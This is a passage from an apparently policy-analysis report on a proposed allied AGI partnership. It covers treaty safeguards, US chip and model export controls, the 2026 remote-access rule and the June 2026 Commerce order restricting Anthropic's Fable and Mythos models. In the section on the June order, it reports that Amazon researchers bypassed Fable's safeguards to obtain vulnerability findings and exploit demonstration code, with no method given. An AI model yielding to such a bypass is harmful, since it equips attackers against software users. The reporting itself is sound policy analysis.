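An American government might accept that version, especially if it also made theft harder, but it would protect allies less than it seems to. Developers need working weights to train or run a model, so a government that seized a data centre at the right moment might obtain a usable copy. Dividing the weights would work best for protecting stored models, unless the chips themselves could enforce the division. MacAskill includes the division only "if technically feasible", and his draft treaty contains neither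 the divided weights nor the kill switches.

### Influence without switches or divided weights

No US government is likely to let foreign leaders turn off data centres on American soil, particularly if its armed forces rely on them. In 1947, leading senators would not tolerate Britain's veto over the atomic bomb, which was far less intrusive. The United States is more likely to accept divided model weights if it keeps a part of the key without which they cannot be unlocked.

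Without either safeguard, allied votes would depend on Washington's willingness to obey the treaty. They would still have some value, because allies could respond to a violation by publicising it, stopping payments, withholding equipment and using any project data centres on their own territory. An American President might also hesitate to break a treaty that Congress had approved.

The value of these responses depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves over several years, the United States would keep needing new chips and money, and allies could punish it for breaking its promises. But MacAskill and Hadshar also consider an intelligence explosion so fast that the first project to build AGI could become, in effect, a world government. In that case, a refusal to supply next year's chips would come too late. The permanent arrangements that MacAskill's draft promises within five years of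 AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, might also come too late.

A limit on the model spec could act as a safeguard sooner than foreign shutdown switches. The treaty gives the example that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. If the developers succeeded in training it that way, the AI would refuse to help an American leader who broke the agreement. Allied experts would need to inspect the training and test the finished model, and they could not rule out that someone would later retrain a stolen copy. But accepting inspectors would be a smaller concession for Washington than accepting foreign shutdown switches.

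### Access to the models

Allies have recently learned that their access to American models is insecure. According to Harris and Cho, export controls cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June 2026. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), apparently a repost of an Axios article, reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) found that Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

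In July the administration was also choosing which American companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Even British officials lost permission to test advanced American models until the White House reversed its decision in October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, thinks the Five Eyes should get priority instead.

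A partnership could offer access in several forms:

| Form | What Washington gives up | What an ally keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Little, since the model stays on the project's servers | Nothing |
| A copy of the weights | The ability to recall the model, and some security | An ageing model, if it has chips to run it |
| A share of revenue | Money | Payments already received |

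MacAskill's draft relies mainly on the first. Members and other countries in good standing may pay to use models that the project has chosen to make available, but none of them, including the founders, is guaranteed access to the most capable model. The draft leaves open whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it. If it does not, the United States could use a new system for months without the allied consent that deployment requires.

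Belfield considers giving members access through an interface or through copies of the model's weights. Under the second option, the project would securely transfer a model to licensed companies or public agencies in member countries, which could adapt it and sell access at home. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would have to prevent licence holders from copying the model or training it for dangerous uses. Allies would get faster service and some business for their own companies, while the United States would have to trust the security of every country that received a copy.

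The United States would find it easier to share revenue than to share control. In MacAskill's plan, qualifying countries split half of the reserved 10% equally and the other half by population. If the project were worth $10 trillion and 190 countries qualified, each would hold a stake worth about $2.6 billion plus $63 per inhabitant. Investors would hold far more, and the eight allied founders' 15% would be worth $1.5 trillion. Allies could also seek a financial return without a treaty by buying shares in AI companies, as Bostrom proposes, but shares would not guarantee them the use of a model.

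MacAskill adds promises to respect other countries' sovereignty and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. The sovereignty promise could reassure a country that feared American domination, if the country believed it. The promise to share resources would be hard to enforce because the draft doesn't define a fair share.

To protect allies against another cut-off, a treaty could entitle them to the same models as American civilian agencies, at the same time, and make any suspension a major decision. But Congress would have to exempt this access from the Commerce Department's powers, or the department could still stop the service alone. Allies could also ask to keep an encrypted copy of the models in their own countries, with an independent trustee who would release the key if the United States ended access without the required vote. The United States would give up less this way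 than by handing over a working copy at the start, and allies with enough chips could keep essential services running while they negotiated.

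## Export controls on chips and data centres

MacAskill's plan would put up to half of a partnership's computing power outside the United States, and almost all of it would run on chips subject to US export controls. The Commerce Department could therefore decide whether an allied site opened and restrict how it operated afterwards. In November 2026 the department extended its controls to cover companies that use the chips remotely, as well as those that buy them.

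### How US law reaches a foreign data centre

The Commerce Department's export office, BIS, keeps a list of controlled goods. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and servers that contain them. The controls apply when someone exports these goods from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the destination, the owner and the use.

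The United States requires a licence to export any advanced chip to some countries, whoever the buyer is. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of these countries at about 40 before the November rule and about 45 after it. None of MacAskill's nine proposed founding countries is among them.

**Owner's headquarters.** Since November 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporting chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Rotterdam therefore requires a licence, even though exporting them to a Dutch company there does not. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.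 Some exporters thought the requirement had lapsed, but BIS told them in May 2026 that it still applied (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The third test is **use**. A shipment that passes the first two can still need a licence because of what the buyer plans to do with the chips. The November rule falls under this test.

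Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still puts them under US law, because TSMC makes them with American software and equipment. They stay under US law after a foreign manufacturer builds them into servers, according to the National Law Review (2026). Allies could not avoid the controls by designing their own advanced chips for TSMC to make. Under the November rule, a factory needs a licence to ship such chips to any country unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers based in the Netherlands or Japan can qualify as authorized.

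### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published a far broader system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required authorisation for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The first tier contained 18 close partners, including all eight of MacAskill's allied founders. They could buy chips with few limits.
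- Most other countries were in the second tier, and each had an allocation. BIS would normally approve licences until the country had used it up.
- The third tier contained China and the other embargoed countries, which BIS would normally refuse.

The tiers divided the European Union. Germany and the Netherlands were in the first tier, while Poland was in the second with Singapore and Israel.

American industry objected immediately. Jason Oxman, who led a technology trade group, said the rule "threatens to fragment global supply chains", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Nvidia's Ned Finkle said it would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security. Both had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that allied governments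 protested too.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to repeal it. Morrison Foerster points out that companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied.

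The repeal removed the country allocations and a control on model weights. It also ended a programme under which BIS could approve a data centre operator once instead of licensing each shipment. Such an approval would have helped a partnership that expected to buy new chips every year or two, though BIS still runs a more general version of the programme.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's website showed no amendment in late November, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions none.

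The rule deals with companies that rent chips they could not buy. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS did require a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, but it was unclear whether one was needed for smaller customers.

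A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give companies from the embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

#### What 12 million units means

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Dividing the limit of 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. For a newer chip with twice the TPP, the limit would be about 380 chips.

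This is very little by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP that Belfield used to define a frontier run in 2024. According to WilmerHale, the Diffusion Rule had let companies ship more than twice as much in a small order without a licence.

The limit applies to the combined total across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share work as a single system. If a partnership linked a Dutch and a Japanese cluster and rented 400 H100s at each to a Chinese company, the total would be 800 and the project would need a licence, even though each site alone would be well below the limit.

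The new limit also covers some customers that the older rule did not. A Chinese company renting 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a data centre uses only 5% of them but exceeds the new limit of 12 million units. The older rule still matters at small sites, where a company using 600 of 1,000 chips is below the new limit but uses more than half the centre.

#### Customer checks and changes of use

Chip suppliers have to ask a foreign data centre what it knows about its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, as Jones Day notes, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.

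The checks cover more than the customer who signs the contract. A Swiss company could rent the chips and use them to train a model for a Chinese company, which would then count as having access to them. Katten advises data centres to find out what customers are training and to reserve the right to audit them or end the contract.

The controls still apply after chips are delivered. If a data centre starts giving a Chinese company access above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though no chip has moved. The owner or operator then needs a licence, whether or not it imported the chips. When suppliers ship chips without a licence, they must warn buyers of this requirement in writing.

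The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, but not systems that generate text, images or software.

#### The 90-day transition

Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies this much computing power have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS says it will consider applications case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the bureau has not explained what it will look for, or what happens to a centre that applies on time and has no answer by the deadline.

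#### Five more countries

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of who will use them. BIS says that chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up with prohibited buyers. It will judge each application partly by how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials.

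Buyers based in the United States, or with an American parent company, do not need a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without one, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. None of this requires a vote in Congress, so an ally with no licence requirement today could face one while its data centre is under construction.

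#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS may not have the power to enforce the whole rule. The 2018 export control law covers goods, software and technology, and WilmerHale questions whether it lets BIS regulate a foreign company that rents out computing power. BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority, which suggests that officials once thought they needed new legislation. A court could narrow the rule, but a partnership would be unwise to rely on that, because Congress could restore the power.

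### A cluster in the Netherlands, in Singapore or with a Chinese member

The table applies these tests to a partnership that buys advanced American chips. Only the members' own researchers use the cluster, except where the table mentions Chinese companies.

| Cluster | Licence for the chips? | Other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, owned by a Dutch-based project | No | Customer checks |
| Singapore, owned by a Dutch-based project | Yes, decided case by case | Customer checks |
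| Singapore, owned by an American company | No | Customer checks and monthly reports |
| Netherlands, with a Chinese company using 1,000 H100s | Yes, decided case by case | Customer checks |
| Netherlands, owned by a Chinese company | Yes, normally refused | Customer checks |

#### The Netherlands

A partnership could install 100,000 H100s at a Dutch site without an export licence. The law firm Katten confirms that data centres in Europe can keep buying American hardware to serve ordinary customers. The project would have to satisfy its suppliers that its members and users are acceptable, which should be easy if they are all allied governments.

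The project would have to be more careful about selling access to its cluster and models. Renting 1% of the cluster to a Chinese company would exceed the limit, and training or supplying a model for one might too. MacAskill wants China to be able to pay for the project's models if China stays in good standing. It is unclear how BIS would measure computing power when a Chinese customer only sends questions to a finished model, so the project would need to settle that before offering the service.

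#### Singapore

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but a project based in The Hague would still need a licence to send chips to Singapore. BIS might grant it readily, since Singapore could offer close cooperation on enforcement, but the project might have to apply again when it wanted newer chips.

Moving the project's headquarters to the United States might avoid the licence requirement, because the exemption depends on where the buyer or its parent is based. BIS wrote the exemption with companies in mind, so the partnership would want confirmation that it covers an organisation owned by several governments. The exemption gives Washington a further advantage in any argument over where to put the headquarters.

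The United Arab Emirates has had a better arrangement since BIS eased its controls on the country in July 2026. Most chips still need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, and buyers on an approved list need none. According to Legal 500, the Emirates kept this treatment under the November rule, though its data centres remain subject to the limit on Chinese customers. A partnership could ask for a similar list of its own sites and operators. Belfield's plan would not need one, because chips that stay in the United States are not exports.

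#### A Chinese member

China's membership alone would not necessarily require an export licence. In MacAskill's plan, China could hold a minority of the shares, receive payments and vote without using the project's computers. The project's ultimate parent would not be Chinese. But BIS expects suppliers to look into direct and indirect Chinese ownership, so suppliers would probably ask BIS for approval anyway.

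A licence would be necessary once a Chinese company used more than 758 H100s or their equivalent. Chinese researchers working on the project's main training runs would pass that limit almost immediately. The rule refers to companies, so it is unclear whether it covers a Chinese ministry or university, but a project this important could hardly rely on that ambiguity.

BIS would consider such a licence case by case, but would normally refuse one for a Chinese-owned cluster or for frontier chips going to China. So the regulations alone do not rule out a Chinese member. Washington would decide, and could decide differently each time the project needed more chips.

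### Smuggling and distrust

Officials call it "diversion" when chips sold to a permitted buyer reach a prohibited one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) cites diversion to countries such as China as the reason for the five new licence requirements. A smuggler might set up a company in a third country, import the chips legally and send them on. A licence requirement lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips are exported, while the limit on remote access applies to chips that stay where they are.

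Chip export controls became a more sensitive subject shortly before BIS released the rule. The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang stepped down over a scandal involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and a suspected Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* alleges that Jensen Huang's ties to a woman named Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. These are press allegations, and they do not show how many chips China obtained illegally.

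If a large buyer could mislead the chipmaker or receive its help, a foreign government might also fail to notice the loss of a few thousand chips, which makes it harder for an American official to accept an ally's assurances about its data centres. Allies could back up their assurances with evidence. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could check one figure against the other, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need about 7 megawatts before cooling. A site that reports 10,000 chips but never draws more than 1 megawatt probably keeps most of them somewhere else or has not switched them on.

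### Bills in Congress

The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, would let it control access to chips through cloud services. It would also settle the doubts about the November rule in Washington's favour. The bill has some support in both parties but had not become law by mid-November. Unless the outgoing Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

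The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to reveal their location. One method is for a computer at a known location to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A computer in Amsterdam could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to China. It could not show whether someone in China was using the chip remotely, so the project would still have to check its customers.

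Allies might dislike having American chips report from their data centres, but they would give up little control and could ask the United States to require fewer export licences in exchange. They would want the chips to report only their location, and would want to know whether Washington could switch the chips off.

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Congress left it out of that year's defence act. The bill would not have delayed chips for a cluster in an allied country such as the Netherlands, but a law that put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones would. The partnership's allied members could then have to wait behind American companies competing for the same chips. A treaty could prevent this by giving the project's orders the same priority as American ones,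 wherever the chips were going.

### Chip sales to China

The Trump administration relaxed some controls on China while tightening those on third countries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips for China. BIS now considers these sales case by case if they meet certain conditions, including that the chip is already on sale in the United States.

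Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but BIS still reviews its companies' applications for H200 chips case by case, as it does those from Chinese companies. An ally could fairly complain about this. Allies may also suspect that Washington relaxes its security rules when it stands to earn money, because it takes 15% of the revenue from some chip sales to China.

The complaint is weaker for the newest chips, which BIS would normally refuse to license for China but might license for Singapore. A partnership in the Netherlands, Germany or Japan could buy them without applying for a licence. Washington could also argue that licensed sales, unlike smuggling and hidden rentals, let it know who has the chips and how many they have.

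But the policy weakens the American case for tight control over partners. A partnership would ask Dutch and Japanese companies to give up Chinese customers, and their governments would have to explain this to voters while Nvidia sold H200s in China. Allies could reasonably ask for a rule that binds every member, so that Washington could not license the sale of a chip to China after asking the others to withhold it. Trump would probably resist such a rule because it would give foreign governments a say over American exports.

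## Export controls on models, know-how and foreign staff

An American company that ships chips abroad can name the buyer, quantity and destination in advance. But partners building a model together would exchange weights, code and training methods every day, and many of the methods would not exist when they applied for a licence. They would also employ one another's citizens. If an American gave a talk in California on a controlled training method to one citizen from each of the other eight founding countries in MacAskill's proposal, the speaker would make eight deemed exports, one to each country, even though the talk took place in the United States.

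No US rule has specifically controlled AI model weights since November 2026. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used a private letter to stop all foreign access to two models within hours.

### The 2025 control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, the same threshold Belfield used to define a frontier run. According to a legal analysis republished on Mondaq, it did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it. BIS thought that no existing model met the definition but expected some to do so soon.

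The classification left out three groups of weights:

- weights that the developer had published
- weights of closed models built on published ones with limited further training (up to 10^25 operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher)
- weights of closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model

The last exclusion would have loosened the control over time, because each larger model that someone published would have freed more closed ones.

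Exporters needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse licences for countries outside a list of close allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. A licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies based in the listed countries receive weights without a licence if the exporter met certification and reporting requirements. Permanent employees of companies based there did not need deemed-export licences either.

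### What remains of it

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but left its text in the regulations, so accounts of the law from the following year conflict. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the weights control as rescinded, while a July 2026 article on Mondaq warns that Commerce could start enforcing it again without notice. The same article reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the announcement ending enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

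On 19 November 2026, BIS's new chip rule deleted the classification for model weights and the related rule on foreign-trained weights, as Holland & Knight and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) report. It also deleted the exception for allies.

A partnership therefore no longer needs a licence merely because it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but some older controls still apply. BIS can require licences for exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and the State Department's arms rules could cover a model built for military use. In May 2025 BIS also warned foreign companies about training models for Chinese companies. If such a model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, BIS might add the foreign company to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according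 to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has often sent these letters to American chip companies about sales to China. The letters take effect at once and BIS does not publish them, so an ally might learn of one only when a service stopped.

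### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

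The rest of the episode took three weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce orders Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Unable to check users' nationality, Anthropic switches both off for everyone. |
| 18 June | House members from both parties ask the administration to explain the restrictions. |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sues to overturn the order. |
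| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide. |

Anthropic received the first letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

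The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts the company's account.

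On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos to organisations named in an annex without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable but not Mythos.

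Lutnick's letter of 30 June ended the requirement for both models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

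Allies did not regain access to everything. Anthropic restored Mythos only to a set of American organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and international partners. In July, the model was still limited to approved American institutions, according to the article on Mondaq. Because a licence was no longer required, allies waiting for Mythos could not apply for one or appeal a refusal.

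BIS has kept the option to do this again. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily before releasing a model, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 export control law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on the BIS regulation on military intelligence. He feared that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would use the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026).

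That fear could justify keeping the models from China and Russia, but the order also covered Britain and Japan. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also contrasts the order with earlier is-informed letters, which usually dealt with particular buyers.

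Anthropic may not have exported anything. When a user in London types a question and gets an answer, the model's weights stay on a server. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that BIS needs a new law to control remote access.

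The deemed-export rule, which applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner, creates a similar difficulty inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that potential access does not count as a release under a 2016 BIS rule, and that Fable's users never see its weights or source code. The deemed-export rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

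Commerce could plausibly reply that foreign developers can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation transfers enough of a model's abilities, the difference between using the model and obtaining its technology becomes less clear. But the law permits a similar risk with object code, which weakens this argument.

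The other reply is that some answers might themselves count as technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that an answer explaining how to build a controlled cyberattack tool might qualify. This would support a ban on certain answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones.

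Commerce's legal authority is strongest over the weights, which are the technology itself and which partners would have to share. The legal doubts about the June order therefore protect an ally that only uses an American model far more than one that helps build it. Even for users the protection is slow, since foreigners had already lost 18 days of access when Commerce lifted the order, a week after the lawsuit began.

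### How allies reacted

At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that relied on them. He was speaking at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, reports that the order angered Europeans and took the models away from people defending computer systems. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington may have had a legitimate security concern or may have overreacted, but that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally.

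The evidence favours Christakis on intent. The order did not single out Europe. It also cut off Americans, and Commerce withdrew it after Anthropic changed its safeguards. But Macron's warning doesn't depend on intent, because an ally that runs a hospital or a tax office on an American model loses the service if access is cut off, whether Washington meant to punish it or overlooked its needs.

Allies can turn to Chinese models if the United States restricts access to its own. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked above Fable on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights. A government can run a model with published weights on its own computers, so a letter from the US government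 would not cut off its access. However, an ally that used Chinese models could lose its place in an American partnership, as Turkey lost the F-35 after buying a Russian air defence system.

### An engineer, a data centre and a ministry

Suppose a partnership trains a closed model in California with 10^27 operations. A Dutch engineer works in the laboratory, a data centre in South Korea holds a copy of the weights, and a British ministry uses the model over the internet. The model is not military, and no Chinese company is involved.

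| Case | What is exported | To whom | Permission needed in December 2026 | After a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer | Code, weights and methods she sees at work | The Netherlands, through her | None specific to model weights | A licence or an exemption for staff |
| Korean data centre | A full copy of the weights | The centre's operator | None specific to model weights | A licence for any further transfer |
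| British ministry | By BIS's older advice, nothing | Nobody | None for ordinary use | A licence, if the order is lawful |

#### The Dutch engineer

When a laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer, the law treats this as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If she was born in India and later became Dutch, the export is to the Netherlands. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, showing her the technology is no longer an export.

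Under the 2025 rule, she probably would not have needed a licence, as a permanent employee of a company based in a listed country. She now needs none for the weights because the control no longer exists. She could still need a licence for other technology in the laboratory, particularly if she moved to a military project. The State Department would then decide, and the AUKUS exemption would not help her because it does not cover the Netherlands.

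A letter like June's would stop her work the same day. Rozenshtein notes that such controls can keep out the researchers needed to fix a model's flaws. He thinks that over time the controls would also make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

#### The Korean data centre

Sending the weights to Korea is an export in the ordinary sense. If BIS had enforced the rule in 2025, the laboratory could have used the exception for allies. Now that the rule has been repealed, neither the weights themselves nor the chips in the centre need a licence.

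If the Korean operator passed controlled technology on to Japan, that would be a re-export and might need American permission. Showing the technology to an Indian engineer in Seoul would be a deemed re-export to India.

A new letter could forbid updates and further transfers, but the copy in Korea would remain. Because of this, Korea would be safer in a dispute than the other two members, and American officials would probably demand the strictest conditions before the first transfer.

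#### The British ministry

The ministry never receives the model's weights, and under BIS's older advice it needs no licence to use the model. But if an official asked how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer itself might be technology that requires a licence.

In June, the US Commerce Department treated giving access to a model as an export. Under that interpretation, the laboratory would need permission before the ministry could use the model at all. A court might reject the interpretation, but the ministry would have no service while it waited for a ruling.

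### Ways to permit joint work

A partnership could apply for permission case by case or ask Washington to permit its work in advance. The choice affects how much paperwork its researchers face and how easily an American administration could stop their work.

#### Individual licences

The laboratory could apply to BIS for a licence for each foreign employee, site or category of technology that needed one. BIS shares applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, which could each raise concerns. Individual licences would work well for a few large transfers, such as sending the finished weights to Korea, but poorly for daily research, because a licence has to describe what the laboratory will share and researchers cannot describe methods they have not yet discovered.

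Commerce needs less agreement from other departments to restrict an export than to license one. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the other three departments, and the June letter did not go through interagency review. BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice.

#### A licence exception for members

BIS could write an exception that lets vetted organisations in member countries exchange project technology without separate licences. It could base this on the deleted exception for allies, including its list of countries, certificates and reports. For joint development, BIS would have to extend that exception beyond model weights to training code and methods, and to staff who move between sites. The State Department would need to write a matching exemption for military work.

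A licence exception for members would save a great deal of time, but BIS could remove it quickly by changing the regulation. BIS filed its November rule on the 16th, and the old exception was gone within three days. BIS could also leave the members' exception in place but override it with a new control. The November limit on data centres, for example, allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise.

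#### A list of trusted partners

Commerce could name the ministries, laboratories and data centres that may take part, as it did in the annex to the letter of 26 June. It issued that list two weeks after the original order, much faster than Congress could act, and the list covered foreign employees of the named organisations. A partnership could start with such a list while its members negotiated a more permanent arrangement.

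It would also be the easiest arrangement to undo. The Commerce Secretary could remove one ministry by letter, effective the same day, without publishing a reason. Allies could ask for a published list, a fixed notice period and a right to reply before removal. Commerce might agree to these as policy, but a later Secretary could drop them.

#### A statute

Congress could permit exchanges between members by statute and limit the Commerce Department's power to interrupt them. Repealing that permission would then require a new law, which would normally take months and need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress would probably still exclude some technologies, as it did for AUKUS.

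A statute that only required BIS to create an exception would offer little of this protection, because BIS could still use is-informed letters to stop project work. The statute would have to prohibit that except in defined emergencies. It would also have to deal with the President's separate emergency powers over foreign transactions, which the Treasury has already used to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

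The Remote Access Security Act would instead strengthen Commerce's power over remote users such as the British ministry, so allies should want Congress to add an exemption for the project before passing it.

| Route | Who can end it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Commerce | The same day |
| Exception for members | Commerce, by a new rule or by a letter to one company | Days by rule, the same day by letter |
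| List of trusted partners | The Commerce Secretary | The same day |
| Statute limiting Commerce's powers | Congress, normally with the President | Usually months or longer |

No administration is likely to give up all its emergency powers over a dangerous model, and allies might not want it to. Even Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could let Commerce suspend sharing at once but require it to give the members its evidence and apply the same suspension to American users. The suspension could lapse after 14 days unless the other departments agreed to extend it. Under that rule, the order of 12 June would have needed their approval to continue past 26 June.

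## Theft, spying and trust between members

Even with every export licence it needed, a partnership would have to keep its models and methods secret. American officials have reason to fear that a rival would steal them through a less careful ally. The allies would share that fear and also worry that Washington might take over the project once it succeeded. Some protections against foreign spies would make a takeover easier.

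### What each side has to fear

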